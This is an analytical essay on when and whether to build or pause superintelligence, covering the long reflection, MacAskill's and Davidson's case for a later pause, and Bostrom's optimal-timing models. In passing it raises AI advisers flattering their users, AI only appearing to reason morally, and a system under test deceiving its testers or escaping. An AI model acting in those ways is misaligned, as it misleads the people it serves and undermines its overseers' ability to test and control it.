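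The case starts with how much thinking AI could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research would speed up greatly, and they think a century of technological progress would then probably take less than ten years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post by one of their colleagues at the research organization Forethought, applies the idea to ethics, arguing that a few years of reflection with AI might achieve much more than people could alone in a thousand.

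Estimates of the long reflection's length have fallen accordingly. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) contrasts MacAskill's 2018 figure of ten thousand years with a recent essay on viatopia that suggests the process might not take very long. Torges has the impression that people in the field now seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months.

A shorter period of reflection leaves less time for disaster. If each year brings a 1% chance of catastrophe, humanity has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through a thousand years, but a 95% chance of getting through five. Even if advanced AI raised the yearly risk to 10%, the chance of getting through five years would be 59%. These invented figures favor building AI first, because they leave out the risk of building it. They also assume that people reflect for a thousand years without first reducing the yearly risk, which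 Ord would not recommend.

AI could improve the quality of deliberation as well as its speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine systems that check arguments, point out attempted manipulation, and discuss a hard question for as long as anyone likes. They cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggests that the AI succeeded mainly by citing relevant facts. This is encouraging for factual disputes, but it is weaker evidence that AI could help with disputes over values, where people may agree on every fact.

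MacAskill has found AI useful in his own philosophy. In an interview summarized in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he describes a new theory of population ethics, on which extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. ChatGPT helped him formalize parts of it that were beyond his mathematical training. But mathematics is the easiest part of philosophy to check, and whether AI is competent at the rest is more contentious.

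AI might also help people reach agreements. All major countries would probably prefer a world without biological weapons, but each finds it hard to verify that the others are complying with a ban. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that new technology could monitor compliance without exposing other secrets and make promises harder to break, and that AI brokers could look for deals nobody had noticed. If they are right, a world with advanced AI might find it easier than ours does to agree on a long reflection.

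*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) goes further and argues that superintelligence could reason about morality better than any human. It correctly notes that people judge the same case differently depending on how it is described, fail to do what they believe is right, and only occasionally examine their moral commitments. But much of the argument follows from defining superintelligence as better than us at everything, and it gives no reason to think that the first AI to reach human level in science will also be a wise moral adviser.

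A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* worries about long chains of reasoning that are never checked against experience. Any step might be wrong, so a mind that thinks faster can also make mistakes faster. An argument with fifty steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, has only about a 36% chance of being right throughout. The commenter thinks people must try things out in ethics too, and would rather they reflect while expanding into space than wait until they have finished reflecting. AI could catch some of the errors by approaching the same question in many different ways, but it can't quickly find out what it is like to live for forty years under a new set of values.

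Torges makes a related distinction between learning, or forming more accurate beliefs, and becoming, or changing what one values. AI can speed up learning, but becoming still happens at a human pace. Someone might hear all the best arguments about animal suffering in an afternoon but need years to start caring about it. If so, a month of reflection would leave people much better informed but with roughly the same values.

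### What can wait for aligned superintelligence

MacAskill and Moorhouse examine a tempting argument for leaving nearly everything to AI. If somebody builds superintelligence and it is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems. On this argument, alignment is therefore the only problem worth working on now.

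They think this is often right. If AI will soon discover drugs much faster than people can, a chemist searching by hand today helps only until that AI arrives. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. Donors face a similar question. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable to spend charitable money on AI labor during an intelligence explosion, when AI does the work of AI researchers and progress accelerates sharply.

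But MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the general conclusion, because some problems arise before there is an AI that could solve them. During an intelligence explosion, a group of people might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance of power, because the group would control it too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since seizing power is easier for an AI when it is helping willing people who already have a lot of power.

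The people who seized power in this example could also have an aligned AI, and it would solve their problems. This is a weakness in the original argument, where "aligned" sounds like "good for everyone".

Other problems can only be solved before they arise. Neither the United States nor China can be sure yet of building superintelligence first, so they could agree now that the winner will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would value a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources more than a 20% chance of getting everything, so both have a reason to sign. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason, even if a superintelligence could draft a much better treaty.

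Even when AI could help in time, people must be able and willing to use it. Procurement or privacy rules may bar officials from using the best systems. Officials may also ignore advice they dislike, just as many politicians now choose advisers for their loyalty. An AI could make this worse by flattering whoever asks. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start now on removing such obstacles, deciding what character AI advisers should have, and making sure that more than a handful of people can consult them.

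Advanced AI would also create new problems very quickly. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" imagines the technological and political history of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers might help significantly, but human brains and institutional timetables would still limit how fast people could make good decisions. So building aligned AI first probably also requires a slowdown, after people have built the AI and before it transforms everything else.

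MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend delay in one case, suggesting an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, at least for a while, so that people have time to deliberate with superintelligent help. This applies the option value argument to space. Ord would also apply it to building superintelligence, whereas *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about how to get ready for superintelligence.

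### If someone will build it anyway

Some supporters of building aligned AI first think that refusing to build would not prevent superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also calls for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. But in a sequel two months later, he described stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable".

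The earlier formula supports his argument if a rival is certain to build. Then s is 0 and waiting is worth L − 10, which is −30 in the original example, while building now is worth at least 20. Even if the rival would do as well as we would, making L 20, waiting is worth only 10.

The result depends on that certainty and on having no influence over the rival. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, accepts that China is close behind the United States but concludes that the two countries probably need a deal. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much too short for that. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only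 if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an earlier proposal from the same group to delay superintelligence until 2040, based on the view that people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. So someone can believe superintelligence is coming and still want many more years to deliberate first.

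Amodei also has a commercial interest in the answer. Williams (2026) similarly argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, the movement MacAskill helped found, has grown too close to AI companies. An interest doesn't make an argument wrong, but when a leading developer predicts that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, its own work is one reason the prediction may come true.

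### Pausing now or pausing later

MacAskill favors a pause, but not yet. According to the transcript of his interview with Wiblin, recorded in February 2026 for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he wants developers to slow down, and perhaps stop for a time, once AI can do AI research. He argues that progress could then be at its fastest and most dangerous. By that point, people would also have better AI to help them, more governments would have noticed what was happening, and safety researchers could study the systems that come just before the most dangerous ones.

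He thinks a ban on training more capable models now would do harm because it would give less scrupulous developers time to catch up with the few leading companies, which he considers surprisingly sensible. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips during the ban. If one of them broke it, progress could be faster than without the ban, because the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on the computing power available at the time. For the same reason, he would like algorithms to improve sooner, so that AI starts automating research while the world has fewer chips. He finds a limit on computing power more promising, but worries that chip factories and power stations would be ready to use as soon as the limit ended.

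MacAskill also sees easier ways to reduce the risk. The US government could require every leading company to write down how its AI should behave and give strong evidence that the AI behaves that way and has no hidden goals. He thinks this would cost little and is much more likely to happen than an international pause.

These reasons count against particular kinds of pause more than against pausing early. A treaty that covered the slower developers and limited chip production as well as training would address much of Amodei's concern about catching up and stockpiling. But such a treaty would be harder to get, which is his point about easier wins. It is also unclear how far off his preferred time for a pause is. By September 2026 he thought AI had been advancing drastically fast since roughly that summer, so that time may be soon.

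*Idea* (MacAskill 2026), a forum post from the same week as the interview, sketches what the later pause might involve. An expert panel would confirm that AI had crossed a defined threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention to decide what to do next. The timing is meant to let delegates use advanced AI while there is still time to avoid catastrophe. But a month is very short. If Torges is right, delegates can learn a lot in that time but will hardly change what they want.

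*Better Futures Highlight Week* (Tremlett, 2026) introduced a week of discussion on the EA Forum that April, during which the question of timing came up again. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Dai wondered why MacAskill did not support pausing immediately. MacAskill expects that if humanity survives, the future will achieve, on average, only about 5% to 10% of the value it could. Dai argued that many opportunities to improve on this exist only during the transition to advanced AI, including its early stages, and that we permanently give them up by not pausing. People could use a pause to study how philosophy works, for instance, or to persuade AI companies to consider building AIs that are uncertain about morality and want to do what is actually good.

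Tom Davidson, another Forethought researcher, replied that a pause would be much more useful, "plausibly by 10x", once AI could help significantly with these problems. He would prefer an international pause in two years to one now. He called his views very tentative and added that a world about to pause internationally would be better than the actual one.

Dai asked why there could be only one pause, since an early one could create the machinery and precedent for another, and researchers could use it to make the next AIs better aligned and better at philosophy. Davidson replied that he had been thinking of society as having "limited chips to spend on pausing", which he thought reasonable if irresponsible developers might catch up or if people alive now want AI's benefits in time to survive. He accepted that pausing today might make a future pause more likely, but said it might also make one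 less likely if people saw nothing useful come of it. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come of pausing shortly after GPT-4.

Suppose a pause now is worth 1 and a pause in two years is worth 10, ignoring the costs of both. If society can manage only one pause, it should wait if the later one has more than a 10% chance of happening. If it can manage two, it should also pause now, unless doing so reduces the chance of the later pause by more than 10 percentage points. Davidson's factor of ten is a strong reason to wait only if pausing now would make a later pause much less likely.

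Neither of them has much evidence about that. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does give Dai some unexpected support, because it describes opportunities that disappear early, the kind he fears losing. For example, the United States and China can still make a deal while neither knows who will win the AI race, and a pause would give them more time to do so.

They also disagree about how useful the later AI would be. Dai fears that AI will speed up mathematics, technology and the manipulation of people much more than philosophy, which offers little quick feedback to train on. AI might even slow philosophy down by convincing people of bad ideas. Davidson expects philosophy to speed up more than experimental science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Dai has also found this plausible in another discussion. If AI turns out to be poor at philosophy, the factor of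 ten largely disappears for the questions Dai cares about most.

### Advice, shares or a handover

People who want to reflect with AI's help disagree about how much of the reflecting humans should still do themselves. In the most cautious arrangement, which MacAskill proposed in 2018, AI advises and people decide. This requires only that the AI be intent-aligned and honest, and people can stop using an adviser that turns out to be bad, at least if no small group controls the AI.

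Human attention limits how much AI can help people reflect. Dai points out that every argument has counterarguments, which have counterarguments of their own, so the number grows exponentially. AI could produce more of them than anyone could read in time, and people might still draw the wrong conclusion. Different people might also get different answers, and Dai asks what Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, tells Musk about philosophy.

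A different approach is to give each person a share of the resources in space to use more or less as they like, and to let people trade, so that nobody has to settle which moral theory is right. MacAskill's reasons for spreading power widely give this approach some support. In his interview with Wiblin, he says that any single ruler probably has the wrong moral views, even after reflecting, and would be less likely to reflect well without equals to argue with.

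Trade between people with different values could do a lot of good. *For A Deep Reflection* describes two theories of population ethics: totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and a critical-level view, which adds up how far each life is above or below some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.5, and a totalist plans to create 1,000 lives with a welfare of 1. The plan is worth 1,000 to the totalist and −500 to a critical-level theorist. If the totalist instead creates 450 lives with a welfare of 2, the plan is worth 900 to the totalist and 225 to the critical-level theorist. The totalist loses 100 and the critical-level theorist gains 725, so a modest payment to the totalist could leave both better off.

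But the same market would also reward threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could create digital beings and make them suffer in order to extort people who care about them. The people most willing to do such things would then gain power, and a system of shares would need an authority strong enough to stop them. People also might not reflect before using their shares. Dai thinks that the vast majority lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way.

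The boldest proposal is to let AI do the reflecting and act on its conclusions. The best argument for it compares AI with the people who would actually decide, rather than with the best philosophers. In a discussion with Dai, one participant asked whether MacAskill accepted a version of this argument, according to which Anthropic's AI, Claude, already reasons better about philosophy and has better starting values than the US president, Musk or the general public. AI also thinks much faster, which matters if the important decisions come within months. The participant personally agreed with Dai that the best course would be to pause AI and enhance human intelligence.

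In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse sees no strong reason why AI could not engage in genuine moral reasoning, but he takes seriously the worry that an AI might only appear to do so while telling people what they want to hear. Developers find it much easier to train a skill when there are plenty of uncontroversially right answers, which ethics lacks.

Even perfect reasoning would not satisfy everyone. Moorhouse describes a view he calls "humanity forever", on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of what we care about today, however much moral reflection went into it. Others think a great future has to be radically different from humanity as it is now. *Meta-ethics and AI* treats it as inevitable that human ethics and AI's own ethics will eventually diverge. If so, people who handed over the reflection to AI would have to accept conclusions they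 might never have reached themselves, and they might be unable to undo the handover. Handing over reflection requires much more trust than following advice, so the arguments for AI advisers don't by themselves justify it.

In practice, it may be hard to get AI's help with reflection without also handing it the final judgment. MacAskill tells Wiblin he expects people to leave more and more decisions to AI as they come to trust it. Dai thinks many will be tempted to let AI settle philosophical questions too, especially if fast-moving technology makes those questions urgent. A society that had chosen to keep the final judgment for itself could end up giving it to AI without ever deciding to.

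## The case that waiting closes off futures too

Waiting closes off the future for the people who die in the meantime, about 170,000 every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) bases a case for limited delay on these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die fairly soon without surgery. He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette is safe. Surgery could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many more years of better health. Waiting for a more skillful surgeon might be wise, but not for too long.

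Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective also counts everyone who might exist later. In the discussion under the paper, he says he would not endorse the person-affecting perspective all things considered, but thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethics.

### The 97% threshold

The simplest version of the argument compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would enable medicine to stop aging and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live another 1,400 years or so on average.

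If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. Never launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the comparison is between 60 years and 40, and the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If life after the launch is also twice as good, this threshold rises to 66.7% and the earlier one to 98.6%.

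Bostrom told critics that the 97% figure is only the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be very misleading. A small chance of an enormous gain can account for most of an average. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately, even though the flip would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

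A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that its formula gives the same value to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the outcomes match on some measure. This is a fair defense of his ethics, but it also means the formula leaves out much of what people would care about.

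The threshold also depends on everyone getting the treatment. If only one person in ten did and the others lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%. If only one in a hundred did, the threshold would be about 25%. The formula treats death as the worst possible outcome, but another commenter worried about a superintelligence that obeys a few powerful people, who could then treat everyone else however they liked.

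### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never, so Bostrom next asks when to launch. In this model people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5%, a year before the launch, and at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk p(t) of a catastrophic launch by a fixed fraction g each year. If people launch after t years, their expected remaining years of life are

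(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

Suppose research reduces the risk by 10% a year, which makes p* about 18.6%. If the risk is now 20%, another year of research would lower it to 18% and raise the chance of success from 80% to 82%, an improvement of one part in forty. But one person in forty would die during that year, so the gain and the loss nearly cancel.

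These are some of the best waiting times in the paper:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait | never launch |
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
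| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The longest waits are justified when the initial risk is high and research progress is slow but still worth having. If research makes no progress, waiting achieves nothing, and if progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and a long wait is unnecessary.

Three refinements change these times. The first is a discount rate, for people who care less about years further in the future. Most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, so discounting reduces their value. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth only about 1.8 times a 40-year one, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting increases the best wait from zero to 29 years.

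Bostrom then supposes that life after the launch is twice as good, which removes the 29-year wait. If the improvement is large enough, discounting even becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Finally, he allows for people valuing an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. Using a typical estimate from health economics, the wait in the same example becomes 4.4 years, after which people would launch with a 48% risk of extinction. If safety research reduced the risk by 10% a year instead, they would wait 8.4 years and launch with a risk of about 21%. Each wait ends when further delay would do people now alive more harm than good, even though superintelligence would still not be safe in any ordinary sense.

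### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom divides the time before the launch of superintelligence into two phases. Phase 1, the current one, lasts until a system is capable enough to launch. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and deployment at scale.

He expects safety research to go best early in Phase 2. Before Phase 2, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it begins, they can test the real system in confined conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. But they would solve the easiest problems first, so progress would slow. In his main example, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that.

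If a superintelligent system existed today with a 5% risk of killing everyone, the best pause in Bostrom's model would be 3.6 months. At 20% or 50% it would be 1.3 years, and at 80% or more it would be 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly when his assumed rate of safety progress drops, so he recommends a short pause largely because of his guess about how long fast progress lasts. After 1.3 years the risk has only about halved, so a system that started at 50% would still have a 26% chance of killing everyone.

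Bostrom also considers what happens if people can shorten Phase 1, the time before the system exists. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, the risk is now 20% or 50%, and safety research reduces it by 5% a year until the system arrives. If people could have the system immediately, the best plan would be to take it, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed. If it were 20 years away, they would launch 18.7 years before that date. If the risk were 80% and the system five years away, they would not speed up its arrival, and would pause for 2.2 years after it arrived. Bostrom sums up the plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he doubts that anyone can change the arrival date much.

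The pause resembles the late one that MacAskill and Davidson favor, and both depend on the claim that most of the learning requires the system itself, which makes it "dependent" in the terms used earlier for oil wells. If Bostrom is right about that, a period with tool AI alone would miss the most productive time for safety research.

But Bostrom's models assume that all the danger from superintelligence comes from launching it. A system under study might deceive its testers or escape, so building it could itself be dangerous, and rushing to build it would leave less time to prepare. Bostrom acknowledges that systems close to superintelligence could make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. In his model, however, this raises the death rate during the pause and so shortens the best pause. If the death rate doubles, the best pause for a system with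 a 20% risk falls from 1.3 years to under seven months.

### Launching when the tests allow it

In another model, Bostrom drops the assumption that the people deciding know how risky the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time they reduce the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

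The first test comes about two months into the pause, when the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. After every result, people decide again whether to launch or keep working.

If the system would have been available immediately, the average wait with tests is 1.4 years for a system with an initial risk of 1%, 4.9 years at 50%, and 8.9 years at 99%. Averaged over all seven possibilities, testing lengthens the wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress is faster in the later years of the pause, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk. Testing makes people better off in both cases because they can launch safe-looking systems early and hold back the others.

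This applies the earlier forest example's point about the value of learning to a laboratory. It has the same weakness, which Bostrom acknowledges, because tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans when a system fails.

### Different patients

People who agree about the risk would still disagree about the best launch date, because they expect to live for different lengths of time. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Ignoring discounting and quality of life, the rule above implies that someone who expects to live ten more years should want to launch after about four months, while someone who expects to live sixty more should want to wait nearly 13 years.

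The poor and the ill also have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch. Many ethicists give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, a view called prioritarianism, and Bostrom argues that this would favor an earlier date. Another view is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from further years. This would favor a later date, because it gives more weight to the young, who have not yet had those seventy years. Bostrom suspects that this view reflects the illness and loneliness that often come with old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

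People also care about each other, so grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want to hurry for their parents'. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. That seems plausible for family members who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the grandchildren people hope to have.

### What else a delay could close off

Deaths from aging are the most certain loss from delay. A delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and the misuse of existing AI, which a well-aligned superintelligence might help prevent. A catastrophe that killed billions but left survivors would matter enormously to people now alive, even if civilization recovered.

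Other losses would come from the restriction itself. A government moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent, either by law or through repeated extensions. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who always intends to get into the cold water in a minute. It could happen even if everyone were rational, because if the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each generation would have good reasons to wait a few more decades.

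Enforcing a ban could also do damage. A worldwide ban needs an authority that can find and stop violators, and Bostrom fears that such an authority could push the future toward totalitarianism. Without such an authority, development could move to secret programs or to the least cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military, reducing public oversight and increasing the risk that someone would use AI to seize power.

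Like MacAskill, Bostrom worries that computing power built up during a pause would make progress more abrupt afterward. Better algorithms could have the same effect, and society would have no chance to get used to the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until ordinary computers could run a superintelligence, and after that no government could control it.

Bostrom shares Davidson's worry that pausing too early could make a later pause less likely. He thinks even campaigning for a pause could backfire. If nobody paused and nothing went wrong, people who had warned of danger would lose credibility. Bad regulation could keep safety researchers busy with paperwork, and a bitter public argument could make AI companies and governments unite against their critics.

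Bostrom is most favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but with more danger of misuse. An international prohibition could avoid some problems with military exemptions, but it would be the most likely to become permanent because development could not continue anywhere. The tools-first order needs something close to such a prohibition. Bostrom is more open to a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors verify the suspension.

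One commenter called most of this list straw men, arguing that several items describe failed pauses, while a successful pause would also cover chips and algorithms. The commenter added that governments control nuclear and chemical weapons without having created a global dictatorship. These are good replies to anyone who thinks a pause must end badly. But anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause can't assume it will succeed, so they have to count the failures. In the earlier formula, the failures lower s, the chance that the choice survives, and some also lower L, the payoff if it does not. How likely they are depends on how well pause agreements hold, which Bostrom does not try to estimate.

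He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favoring a rush, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading is fair for the model in which people can shorten Phase 1, where doing so is often optimal, but less fair for the waiting times in the table, some of which are longer than a decade.

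### Could tools save the same people?

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban on developing superintelligence, respond to the medical argument against waiting. They would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, but they call "now or never" a false dichotomy. They point to gene therapy, cancer vaccines and narrow AI for medical research, none of which requires superintelligence. For people who would die too soon to benefit, they recommend brain preservation until medicine can revive them. They also say that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would risk their families' lives for a cure.

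Aguirre makes a similar case for tool AI, which greatly affects Bostrom's result. The 97% threshold assumes that people live 40 more years without superintelligence. If there is instead an even chance that tools and ordinary research will let people now alive reach the same 1,400 years, life expectancy without superintelligence is 720 years and the threshold falls to 49%. If tools were certain to do this, superintelligence would add nothing to lifespan, and no risk would be worth taking to extend life.

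Bostrom accepts the principle. For example, if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of death than they would face in ten years at today's rates. He also models a fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 at the start of the pause. For an immediately available system with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%.

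Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. A commenter found this omission strange in a paper that tries so many rates of safety progress. Bostrom answered that longevity research had been slow so far and that very few people sign up for brain preservation, even though he thinks there is a decent chance it already works. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he considers a further reason to pause late. New treatments also need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. They could therefore arrive too late for many people who are old or ill now, though many of the young could wait for them.

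Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that haste saves nobody if superintelligence kills everyone, including the patients it was supposed to cure. Bostrom's model already accounts for this, because the people who die in a failed launch gain nothing from it. They and Bostrom disagree about the size of the risk. If the risk is 99%, launching now is the wrong choice even in his model. The best delay is about 16 years if research reduces the risk by 10% a year, 58 years if it reduces the risk by 0.1% a year, and forever if there is no progress. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain can therefore accept Bostrom's reasoning and still oppose building superintelligence today.

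### Counting everyone who might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered delay from the impersonal perspective. He estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even counting only people with biological bodies. Despite this loss, he concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

Bostrom held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if a civilization could flourish for more than a billion, each percentage point of risk removes more than ten million years from its expected future. At the rate of loss that Ord gives in *The Precipice*, one part in five billion a year, the same reduction would be worth a delay of about 50 million years. In the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction*,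 Ord says that the long reflection would ideally take thousands of years. He has calculated that humanity could wait for up to millions of years before it began to lose appreciable fractions of the future.

People alive today would not benefit from a delay that long unless technology kept them alive through it. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people has to weigh their deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe, and should put more emphasis on speed. He reaches different conclusions in his two papers because he counts different people in each, so the papers are consistent.

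The impersonal perspective doesn't always favor a very long wait, because other catastrophes could end humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that background risk against the risk of launching. The rule for launching has the same form as before, but the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces the death rate, and a successful launch eliminates that chance. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and safety research reduces the AI risk by 10% a year, people should launch when the AI risk reaches about 0.9%. If the AI risk starts at 20%, that takes 29 years. If the yearly risk from other causes is 1%, they should launch after about eight years, at an AI risk of nearly 9%.

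Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity to take. He also warned that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even larger risks. Better safety techniques could then make things worse if they persuaded such people to launch superintelligence sooner.

Most people are neither wholly selfish nor concerned only with the distant future. Jan Kulveit, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objected that counting healthy years leaves out existing people's desire for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have required earlier generations to gamble everything on very small chances of immortality, which might have wiped out humanity long ago. A third replied that people show little concern for distant generations in how they save,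 vote and have children.

Even a little concern for future generations would make the best wait much longer. One commenter reprogrammed the timing model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. They give up 112 of their 1,120 expected years, and the risk of extinction at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%.

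### Which inputs reverse the result

The constant death rate deserves more scrutiny because it greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that 2.5% of people, or about 200 million, die each year. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year or roughly 0.76% of the population, because most people now alive will die several decades from now. Using 0.76% instead of 2.5% in the rule for launching lengthens the wait from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the overestimate is much smaller than the increase from 8 months to 11 years.

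The table starts from the same case, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, and shows how the best waiting time changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Original timing model | 8 months |
| People discount the future at 3% a year | 2.6 years |
| They also expect life after launch to be twice as good | none |
| They also value extra years less as life gets longer | 1.1 years |
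| Tools double remaining life expectancy to 80 years | 6.6 years |
| People die at today's actual rate | about 11 years |
| People give up 10% of life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |
| Only humanity's survival counts, and other extinction risks are 0.1% a year | 29 years |

Each of the last four rows starts from the original model. A better life after launch would increase the loss from delay in those rows too, and would shorten the wait in the first three.

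The case for a delay of only months is therefore fragile, because it holds only if people have little prospect of long lives without superintelligence, die at an unrealistically high rate in the near future, and care almost nothing about whether humanity outlives them. The case for some limit on delay is stronger, because even in the last row people eventually do better to launch than to keep waiting. But all these models treat delay only as a way to make the technology safer. The justification for centuries of reflection would have to be that people would spend the time learning what kind of future to want.

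## Viatopia: aiming for a society that can still reach good futures

MacAskill now thinks it unwise to assume that learning what future to want must take a long time. His January 2026 essay for Forethought, *Viatopia*, describes viatopia as a state for society to reach rather than a period to go through. A society in that state is on track for a near-best future. People can aim for viatopia without knowing what that future is, just as a teenager can benefit from a good education before she knows what career she wants. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but there could be others.

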